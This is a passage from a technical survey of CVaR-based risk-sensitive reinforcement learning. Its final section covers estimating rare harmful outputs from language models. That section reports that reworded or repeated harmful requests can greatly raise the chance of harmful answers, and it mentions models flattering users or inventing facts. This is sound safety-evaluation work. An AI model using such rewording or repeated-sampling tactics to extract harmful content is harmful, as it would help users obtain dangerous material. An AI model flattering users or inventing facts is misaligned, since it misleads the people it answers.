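In CVaR optimisation, the agent first chooses a policy, and the adversary then chooses the worst ζ for that policy. The optimal value is therefore a maximum over policies of a minimum over ζ, which is 0 in this example. The risk-level method reverses the order by choosing the best action separately for each ζ and then taking the minimum over ζ.

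Reversing the order gives the agent an advantage it doesn't really have. When ζ is 0.4, the adversary concentrates on the −50s, and the agent avoids them by playing safe. When ζ is 1, the risk level in state 1 is also 1, so the risky action is valued at its mean of 40, and the agent takes it. But ζ is part of a hypothetical reweighting used to calculate the CVaR, so the agent can't observe it during a run. In state 1 the agent has to take one action (or one random mixture), and the adversary can then choose the ζ that is worst for that choice.

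A minimum of maxima is never lower than the corresponding maximum of minima, so the method can overstate the best CVaR but cannot understate it. The two values are equal only if the problem has a saddle point, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues had assumed. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error, because the calculation above involves no rounding.

The method's answer comes from ζ = 0.6, where the two actions tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines which action it returns. If it returns the risky action, a team would expect a CVaR of 4 and get −14.

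Bäuerle and Ott's method solves the same problem correctly. At a threshold of y = 10, the expected shortfall below it in state 1 is 24 for the risky action and 10 for the safe one, and in state 2 it is 0. The planner therefore chooses the safe action. The formula gives 10 − (0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 0, and no other threshold gives a higher value. The method can choose the threshold before the policy because it maximises over both, and the order of two maximisations does not matter.

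Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the faulty result, including one that applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that the error went unnoticed because the decomposition does work for evaluation. They thank Yinlam Chow, first author of the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired their work.

The method is still in use. Ni and Lai recommend it for their robust problem and use the same exchange of maximum and minimum in a new algorithm, which lets the degree of uncertainty vary by state and action. With no uncertainty, their new risk measure reduces to CVaR, so the counterexample applies to that algorithm too.

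For VaR, Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition is exact in optimisation as well as evaluation. VaR can be written as a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level among the states, so the exchange again involves two maximisations. For entropic VaR, a decomposition that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 fails even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues' example has two equally likely returns, 0 and 1, and a risk level of 0.75. The decomposition gives about 0.33, but the true entropic VaR is about 0.14.

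### Policies that use the tracked risk level

Evaluation worked in the counterexample because neither policy depended on the tracked risk level. The optimisation method produces a policy that depends on it. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the method can also miscalculate the CVaR of such a policy.

One policy plays safe in state 1 if the risk level is 0.6 or lower and takes the risk otherwise. Its values are in the last row of the table, so the method evaluates it at 4. The lowest value occurs at ζ = 0.6, where the policy plays safe, so in an actual run it always plays safe and its true CVaR is 0.

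The true worst case for the safe action is ζ = 1, when the adversary puts all the probability on state 1. The risk level there would then be 1, but at that level the policy would take the risky action. No risk level both represents the worst case and leads to the action the policy actually takes. Godbout and Durand prove that the evaluation is exact if and only if a consistent assignment of risk levels exists, and that otherwise it is too high.

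When someone uses the planner's own value to measure tail risk, this error always makes the policy look safer than it is. Measuring the CVaR from rollouts avoids the error.

The risk-level method appeared to have another advantage: a single policy would be optimal for every initial α, and the agent would only have to start at a different risk level. Godbout and Durand prove that this is impossible in general. In their example, which has three actions in the first state, initial risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action, but in all three cases the agent reaches the state with a tracked risk level of 0.5.

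The same conflict arises in the two-action problem. At α = 0.3, the safe action is best (CVaR of 0, against −30 for the risky action). At α = 0.8, the risky action is best (6.25, against 3.75 for the safe action). The tracked risk level in state 1 is 0.6 in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the risk level cannot be optimal in both.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They leave open whether a corrected version of the method could find the best policy for one risk level. They describe the budget method as limited to a single level, but this limit applies only if the planner solves for one threshold at a time.

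### Learning without knowing the probabilities

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. A learner that must discover them will sometimes follow inferior policies and so incur regret. Bastani and colleagues proved the first upper bounds on regret for CVaR. Their optimistic algorithm plans as if poorly explored actions might lead to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward for ever, which encourages the learner to try them. The bound is proportional to 1/α and grows with the square root of the number of episodes K, which is the best possible rate.

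Wang and colleagues improved the bound with CVaR-UCBVI, an algorithm that combines optimism with the budget method. In each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from past data and computes the expected shortfall for each state, budget and action. It then lowers these estimates by a bonus, which is larger for actions with little data, and follows the policy that looks best. With S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, the regret over K episodes is at most of order √(SAK)/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of budgets, because the learner can calculate how any reward changes any budget and so never has to explore them.

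This bound is still larger than the lower bound from the first section, which grows only with 1/√α. Wang and colleagues close the gap by assuming that every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a density above some minimum. The regret is then at most of order √(SAK/α).

The single-step case shows where the square root comes from. Let y be the α-quantile of the return. The shortfall below y is zero except in the tail, so its variance is at most α, and the error in its average over N trials is roughly √(α/N). The CVaR formula divides this by α, which gives an error of about 1/√(αN).

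To keep the average regret per episode below a given level, the better bound requires a number of episodes proportional to 1/α, and the general bound requires a number proportional to 1/α². At α = 0.05, these are 20 and 400 times as many episodes as for the mean. In a sequential problem, only the general bound covers pass/fail returns, because they are not continuous. Both are worst-case bounds, and an actual learner may need far fewer episodes.

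### Paying out the reward earlier

When learning from samples, the budget method's only feedback is the shortfall at the end of the run, even if the original problem has informative rewards at every step. This is a drawback, and a problem with no final step provides no feedback at all.

Muni and colleagues identify a related fault in the infinite-horizon version, where a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The standard procedure starts with a table of zeros and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for later states, but because there are no rewards along the way, every update produces another zero. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence guarantee requires a starting table from a restricted class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce when a neural network replaces the table.

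The solution is to reward the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. If the budget is b and the original reward is r, the new reward is b⁺ − (b − r)⁺. The table shows a run with a threshold of y = 4 and no discounting.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the original problem | 2 | −3 | 7 | −4 |
| Budget after the step | 2 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| Reward in Bäuerle and Ott's version | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
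| Redistributed reward | 2 | −3 | 5 | −2 |

The third step earns 7 but counts as 5, because the last two points take the agent past its target. The fourth step loses 4 but counts as −2, because the first two points lost only remove that surplus. The redistributed rewards add up to 2, and the rewards in Bäuerle and Ott's version add up to −2. The totals differ by y⁺, which is 4 here. This difference is the same for every run with the same threshold, so both versions have the same best policy. When y is positive, the redistributed total is the smaller of the return and y, which is also the score that return capping uses.

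With discounting, the budget after each step is (b − r)/γ instead of b − r, and the payments still add up correctly. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates now converge to the right values from any bounded starting table.

Muni and colleagues restrict the budget to a finite, evenly spaced grid. Rounding every budget in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding in the other direction gives an upper bound. If the grid spacing is Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best CVaR. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, that is 1.8 points. Because α is in the denominator, smaller tails need finer grids for the same accuracy. The proof assumes that all rewards are negative or zero, but they explain how to adapt it to positive rewards.

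They also developed a version of Q-learning. After each step, the algorithm updates the entries for every budget at once, since it can calculate how the observed reward affects each one. It converges to the values for the chosen grid if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The experiments used a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moves in an unintended direction. Muni and colleagues ran both planning and Q-learning with 5,000 budget levels and ten random seeds. They then extracted policies for risk levels from 0.01 to 1 and recorded 10,000 rollouts of each.

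As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and the lower tail of its returns shrank. At small α, both methods had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two methods agreed closely except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. Q-learning was more variable in that range. The upper and lower bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer, as the theory predicts.

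These results support the claim that the method optimises the right quantity. They are weaker evidence on whether redistributing rewards speeds up learning, because the main comparison is with a risk-neutral policy, not with Bäuerle and Ott's version or the repaired policy gradients. All the experiments also used tables. A neural network could avoid the grid by taking the budget as a continuous input, but Muni and colleagues leave that to future work.

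## Learning the whole return distribution and acting on its lower tail

The budget method adds a number to the state and needs a value for every budget. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the original state and predicts the whole distribution of each action's return, not just the mean. An agent can then easily calculate each action's CVaR from the prediction and pick the action with the highest CVaR. Many researchers have used this rule, but in general it does not maximise the CVaR of the total return.

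### Predicting quantiles

The network in DQN outputs one number per action, the predicted mean return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) changes the output layer to give N numbers per action, each estimating one quantile of the return. With N = 5, the quantile levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoints of five equal slices of probability.

Quantile regression trains an estimate θ at level τ by comparing it with a target return x:

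loss = τ(x − θ) if x ≥ θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − x) if x < θ.

At τ = 0.1, the loss for an estimate one point too high is nine times the loss for an estimate one point too low. The average loss is therefore lowest when the estimate is the 10% quantile, with a tenth of the targets below it.

The learner does not have to wait for the end of a run to get its targets. It adds the reward it has just received to each of the N quantiles it predicts for the next state. Each estimate then moves by

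step size × (τ − share of targets below the estimate).

Suppose the reward is −6, there is no discounting, and the predicted quantiles for the next state are −15, 4, 5, 9 and 13. With a step size of 1, the update is:

| Quantile level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | −12 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Target | −21 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of targets below the estimate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
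| New estimate | −12.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 |

The 2017 paper uses a smoothed version of the loss (the quantile Huber loss), which makes the steps smaller when the error is less than 1. Every error here is at least 1, so the result is the same.

### From quantiles to CVaR

CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so the learner estimates it by averaging the lowest outputs. At α = 0.4, it averages the lowest two of the five, and the update above lowers the estimate from −5 to −5.2.

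The number of quantiles limits how small a tail the network can represent. Policy A from the first section returns −50 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise. A perfectly trained network with 20 quantiles predicts one value of −50 and nineteen of 10. The lowest two average −20, which is the correct CVaR at α = 0.10. With five quantiles, the lowest level is 0.1, where A's quantile is already 10, so all five predicted values are 10 and the predicted CVaR is 10 at every α.

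The same limit affects larger networks. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) uses 99 quantiles, only one of which lies in the worst 1% of outcomes. This makes CVaR and VaR at α = 0.01 equivalent training objectives, so the study did not train a separate CVaR agent at that level.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed grid. Its network, IQN, takes a quantile level as an input and outputs the return at that level. To estimate an action's CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent averages the outputs at 32 levels drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The network can represent a tail of any size, but it still has to learn rare outcomes from the few examples in its data.

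### Reporting the tail, acting on it and training on it

An agent can predict return quantiles without being risk-averse. The 2017 method, for example, chooses actions by their mean return, both when it acts and when it builds its training targets. A researcher can report the predicted tail without using it to choose actions, use it to choose actions at run time, or use it both at run time and to choose the next action in the training targets.

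These choices can lead to three different behaviours. Suppose an agent can leave at once with a return of 0, or continue to a second state and choose between policies A and B, where B always returns 6. The table assumes accurate predictions and α = 0.10.

| Use of the predicted tail | Second action assumed in training | What the agent does | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | A | Continues and chooses A | 7 | −20 |
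| Choosing actions at run time | A | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing actions at run time and in training | B | Continues and chooses B | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, the agent leaves because its predictions for continuing assume that it will choose A afterwards. It would choose B, so the predictions are for a policy it no longer follows. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) includes an experiment of this kind, in which an agent trained on the mean picks the action with the best VaR at test time.

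Reporting CVaR from the learned return distribution takes no extra work because the predictions already exist, but the value is a prediction rather than a measurement. Errors in the predicted quantiles of later states carry over to those of earlier states, so an evaluator should check the value against the returns of actual rollouts.

### Cautious agents on Atari

Dabney and colleagues acted on the tail both in training and at run time. They tested several attitudes to risk on six Atari games, including a risk-seeking rule and two risk-averse ones, CVaR at α = 0.1 and a milder rule. Both risk-averse agents clearly beat the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault. The CVaR agent did somewhat worse than the risk-neutral agent on Q\*bert and Space Invaders, and the risk-seeking agent did significantly worse on three of the six games.

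These comparisons use average scores, so they don't show whether the CVaR agent had a better lower tail. The results are also surprising, because an agent that maximises the mean should achieve the highest mean if training works perfectly. Dabney and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest that caution may help an agent survive longer, which earns more points in many games. If so, CVaR improved learning in two games for reasons unrelated to the final policy's risk.

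### Optimism for a cautious learner

A learner that avoids bad tails may explore too little. If an action goes badly the first few times, its predicted CVaR is low, and the learner may stop trying it before it has enough data to correct the estimate. The standard remedy, ε-greedy, takes a random action in a small share of steps. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, instead make the learner optimistic about actions it has rarely tried.

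Their algorithm predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced returns, from which CVaR is as easy to calculate as from quantiles. Let F(x) be the predicted probability of a return of x or less, and n the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. For every x below the maximum possible return, the optimistic version is

F̃(x) = max( F(x) − c/√n, 0 ).

This moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the maximum return. The cautious band in the section on measurement did the reverse, moving probability to the lowest return. The learner picks the action with the highest optimistic CVaR, both when it acts and when it builds its targets.

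If c = 0.5 and the learner has lost 50 points in five of 100 trials of policy A, the shift is 0.05, which removes all the losses. A's optimistic CVaR at α = 0.10 is then 10, compared with 6 for B, so the learner keeps trying A. After 400 trials with the same loss rate, the shift is 0.025, which removes only half the losses. A's optimistic CVaR is then −5, so the learner chooses B. The learner first switches to B after about 130 trials.

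When the state is continuous, the learner almost never sees the same state twice, so it cannot count visits. Keramati and colleagues train a second model to estimate how common each combination of state and action is. If one more observation would raise that estimate a lot, the combination is unfamiliar and gets a low count.

For a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states, the procedure provably converges. If c is large enough, the resulting CVaR estimate is, with high probability, at least as high as the true CVaR at every α simultaneously. The proofs do not cover a learner that is also improving its policy, and the experiments used values of c chosen by trial.

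### Machines, HIV and diabetes

The first test was a chain of 25 states in which an agent decides whether to replace a machine. Replacement ends the episode and costs about 23 at the start of the chain but 10 at the end. In the last state, keeping the machine costs 8 on average, but the cost varies widely. The best policy for CVaR at α = 0.25 is therefore to wait until the last state and then replace. An agent choosing at random would get that far about once in 17 million episodes.

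The optimistic learner reached the best CVaR much faster than the same algorithm with ε-greedy exploration. The actor-critic method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh performed badly even on this problem, so Keramati and colleagues dropped it from the other tests. One difficulty they mention is the method's many settings.

In the HIV simulator, six continuous variables describe the patient. Every 20 days, for 1,000 days, the agent prescribes either, both or neither of two types of drug. The reward depends on the amount of free virus, the immune response and the side effects. The original simulator was deterministic, so the policy with the best mean would also have been the policy with the best CVaR. The researchers added random variation to the effectiveness of each drug so that the two policies could differ.

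The paper compares three learners, each trained ten times on CVaR at α = 0.25: the optimistic learner, its ε-greedy version, and IQN with ε-greedy exploration. The optimistic learner reached a higher CVaR sooner than the other two. The paper shows this in learning curves but does not give the final values.

The third simulator models type 1 diabetes. It is an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of certain preclinical trials. The agent chooses insulin doses over ten simulated hours, with random errors in the size and timing of each dose. Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one virtual adult and tested them on three others. The table shows the share of training episodes in which blood sugar was dangerously high or low, with 95% confidence intervals.

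| Virtual patient | ε-greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Optimism roughly halved the number of dangerous episodes because the algorithm found a safe policy sooner. The algorithm does nothing specifically to avoid danger while learning, so Keramati and colleagues recommend it for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

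All the agents in these comparisons were trained to optimise CVaR. Keramati and colleagues left out a risk-neutral agent because it optimises a different objective. The results are good evidence that optimism speeds up learning, but they don't show how much CVaR training improves the tail compared with risk-neutral training.

### Why the highest CVaR at every state is the wrong rule

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that the action rule used by Dabney and colleagues and by Keramati and colleagues optimises neither static nor nested CVaR. Two versions of one lottery illustrate their two counterexamples. The lottery has two rounds, each failing with probability 0.2, and pays 1 unless both fail. The alternative is a certain payment of 0.05, and the risk level is α = 0.10.

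In one version, the agent chooses before the first round. The lottery pays nothing with probability 0.04, so its CVaR is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6, and an agent following the rule correctly chooses it over the payment of 0.05. In the other version, the agent must play the first round, and chooses between the second round and the payment only if it fails. The second round alone fails with probability 0.2, which is more than α, so its CVaR is 0 and the agent takes the payment. The CVaR of the whole run is then 0.05, whereas playing the second round would have given 0.6.

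| Objective or rule | Choice before the first round | Choice after failing the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CVaR at every state | Lottery | Payment |
| Best static CVaR | Lottery | Second round |
| Best nested CVaR | Payment | Payment |
| Best mean | Lottery | Second round |

The rule agrees with static CVaR in one version and with nested CVaR in the other, so it does not consistently optimise either. In the second version, its tail is also worse than that of risk-neutral training, which plays the second round and gets a CVaR of 0.6. More accurate predictions would not fix this, because every number in the example is already exact. The failure also does not come from the agent ignoring its past, because the best policy here depends only on the current state.

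The cause is the time inconsistency described in the previous section. Only a fifth of runs reach the choice after the first round, so the worst tenth of all runs corresponds to the worst half of the runs that reach it. At α = 0.5, the second round has a CVaR of 0.6.

### Tracking a threshold

Lim and Malik's correction combines the predicted quantiles with Bäuerle and Ott's budget method. At the start, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets the budget, here called the threshold s, to the α-quantile of that action's predicted return. It then follows the budget method, calculating each action's expected shortfall by averaging (s − θ)⁺ over the predicted quantiles θ. The training targets use the same rule, so the learner stores the threshold with each transition.

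If the agent predicts that it will play the second round, the 10% quantile at the start is 1, and the threshold is still 1 after a failed first round. The expected shortfall below this threshold is 0.2 if the agent plays the second round and 0.95 if it takes the payment, so it correctly plays on.

However, a learner that already takes the payment can get stuck. It predicts a return of 0.05 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, so its threshold is 0.05. Relative to that threshold, the payment has no shortfall and the second round has an expected shortfall of 0.01, so the learner keeps taking the payment. The same problem arose in the first section, where alternating between policy and threshold never left policy A. Lim and Malik leave open whether their method converges from every starting point, but this example suggests that it does not when the threshold comes from the learner's own predictions.

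Their guarantee is also limited to problems in which a single best policy exists and depends only on the current state, and it assumes that the learner has already found that policy's return distributions. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes this as a special setting. When the best action depends on past rewards, one return distribution per state and action is generally not enough, because future returns also depend on the threshold.

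### Does the correction help in practice?

Lim and Malik first used a task with three decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The riskier reward is better for α above roughly 0.6 over the whole run, but only above roughly 0.8 for the last decision alone. The threshold is lower over the whole run because the variation partly averages out. The original rule is therefore too cautious between these levels. The corrected method had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

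They then trained agents to decide when to exercise an option to sell a stock within 100 days, using simulated prices fitted to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015. The corrected method did better than the original rule and risk-neutral training on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019, especially at low α. The test on real prices had only ten episodes per stock, so CVaR at α = 0.1 depends on each stock's single worst episode.

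In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three random seeds, the corrected method had the best CVaR. The original rule had a worse mean and CVaR than risk-neutral training. Dabney and colleagues had found that the original rule had a better mean than risk-neutral training on this game, but they used a different α and undiscounted scores. Lim and Malik warn that longer training might also change their result.

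*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) used the HIV simulator to compare risk-neutral agents with agents trained on a weighted combination of the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.1. Applying this objective step by step improved the tail modestly, while applying it to the total return substantially improved both the mean and the CVaR. The two versions used different underlying algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The higher mean also indicates that the risk-neutral agents had not found the policy with the best mean, so some of the improvement in the tail may reflect better learning in general.

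### Hedging derivatives

A bank that sells options hedges them by trading other assets whose gains should offset its losses. Most of the risk comes from rare market shocks, so CVaR is a natural objective. But trade sizes are continuous, and *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out that an agent cannot calculate a CVaR for each of infinitely many actions. Researchers therefore train a second network, the actor, to choose actions with a high CVaR, as estimated from the quantile network's output.

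*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines an IQN-style network with PPO, a common policy gradient method, to hedge positions in the S&P 500 index and its volatility. The method draws quantile levels at random and estimates CVaR from those below α. With 32 uniform draws and α = 0.05, there is a 19% chance that none falls below α. Zhang therefore adds a controller that draws low levels more often when the tail has too few samples.

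A separate safety layer checks every trade against fixed limits, such as caps on position size and trading speed. If a trade breaks a limit, the layer replaces it with the closest trade that meets all the limits and records which limit applied. CVaR training, by contrast, makes large losses less likely but does not rule out any particular trade.

Zhang reports smaller tail losses with little change in typical performance. Zhang also reports that the agent broke no limits when the safety layer could satisfy all of them at once, which follows almost directly from the design. The tail result comes entirely from simulated prices and a simulated order book, and Zhang lists the lack of tests on historical data as a limitation. This matters more for a tail objective than for an average, because the agent learns about crashes only from those the simulator generates.

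The training signal also combines each step's loss with the predicted CVaR at the next state, so Lim and Malik's objection is relevant here too. They point out that recalculating CVaR at every state does not necessarily lead to the best CVaR of the final profit or loss.

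## Measuring rare harmful outputs of language models without retraining them

Harmful answers from a language model may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million and receives a million requests a day, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. A test with 1,000 requests would have a 99.9% chance of producing none.

### The worst prompts and the worst answers

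A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. This creates two tails, the prompts the model handles worst and the worst answers it can give to any one prompt.

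Suppose model C always gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never to the rest, while model D gives a harmful answer to every prompt 1% of the time. An evaluator who collects one answer per prompt finds a harm rate of about 1% for both, and has to sample the same prompts repeatedly to tell the models apart. The difference matters because the developer of C can look for the bad prompts and block them, but blocking specific prompts doesn't work for D. A user who repeats any request to D 500 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

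### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests use many prompts but draw only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this misses. They used 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training.

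Each of five small open models first gave one greedy answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at every step. It then generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request. A language model judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
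|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows roughly what share of requests have a harm probability of at least 1 in 10,000, since a request with exactly that probability has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not mean that most of its answers were harmful. The other requests are not necessarily safe, because if 10,000 answers include no harmful ones, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm probability is below 3 in 10,000.

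The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but worse after about 1,000.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, drawing the answers from a related model that produces harm more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a certain prompt, and q(x) the probability that the related model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the related model, the estimate is

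harm probability ≈ (1/k) × sum over i of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q corrects for the change of model, as the weights did when researchers estimated a new policy's tail from an old policy's data.

Suppose the tested model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the related model gives it with probability 0.2. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the tested model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In 500 answers from the related model, about 100 would be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. The standard error is about 9% of the true value, and plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to match that.

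The real saving is smaller because harmful answers come in many wordings, and the related model may not make all of them more likely. Suppose the tested model has two harmful answers, each with probability 0.00005, and the related model gives one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.000001. A sample of 500 answers from the related model will almost certainly miss the second answer, so the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second answer does appear, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is usually too low.

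In the experiments, importance sampling estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples generally agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

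These comparisons cover only requests for which plain sampling found some harm, so estimates far below 0.0001 have no direct check. Even for the requests covered, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only through an interface.

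### Small changes in wording

Because the estimate took less computation, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request matters. They asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each request 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309.

Rewording a question often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. The first estimate is too small to check by plain sampling and may be too low, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

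A second test gives firmer evidence. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples with the original wording and 100 with the rewording that had the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst of 25 rewordings would usually draw more harmful answers than the original even if the original were typical, so these figures show how much wording matters, not that rewording generally makes a request more dangerous. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will get when they ask the same thing in their own words.

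### From test prompts to deployment

An evaluator who has estimated the harm probability for a sample of prompts can predict the worst case among new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, then

P(at least one prompt has a harm probability above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of prompts have a harm probability above 0.5, a sample of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

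Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings, using a random 30% to estimate F and the other 70% as the new prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because there were 25 rewordings per request. Almost every request therefore appears in both parts, and the "new" prompts mostly ask for things the evaluator has already tested. Another limit of using the observed shares for F is that if no test prompt exceeds τ, the predicted risk is zero however many people use the model.

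Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the observed range from the ten test prompts with the highest harm probabilities. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in that score when scores are high. They fit a line to this relationship using the ten highest scores and extend it.

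The rule is simpler in powers of ten. If the most dangerous prompt in n has a harm probability of about 10⁻ᵉ, each tenfold increase in n multiplies e by the same factor. For example, if the harm probability is 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous in 1,000, e falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast harm probability is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000, and about 0.017 for the most dangerous in 100,000.

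Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50). A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250).

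The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

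Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses every other wording that gives the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. Both teams point out that importance sampling could reduce the compute such tests need.

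The largest extrapolation in the paper was three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion prompts from users requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale but did not test this. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which is likely to be false when attackers change their requests in response to the model's answers.

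### CVaR over the worst prompts

The estimates so far treat harm as binary. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) instead grades how harmful each answer is and reports the CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. It tests 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with one answer per model to each prompt.

Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each scored every answer from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. For each dimension, a formula combines the three scores into a value between their mean and their maximum, so that one high risk score counts for more than in a plain average. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 combine to 0.50, compared with a mean of 0.3.

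The total harm score is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four dimensions, where h is the combined score on each dimension. A score of 0.5 on one dimension adds 0.69 to the total, and a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so near-maximal failures contribute most to the total. Higher totals are worse, so the CVaR is the average of the highest 5% of totals, which covers about 45 prompts per model.

| Model | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.05) | 95% interval for CVaR |
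|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
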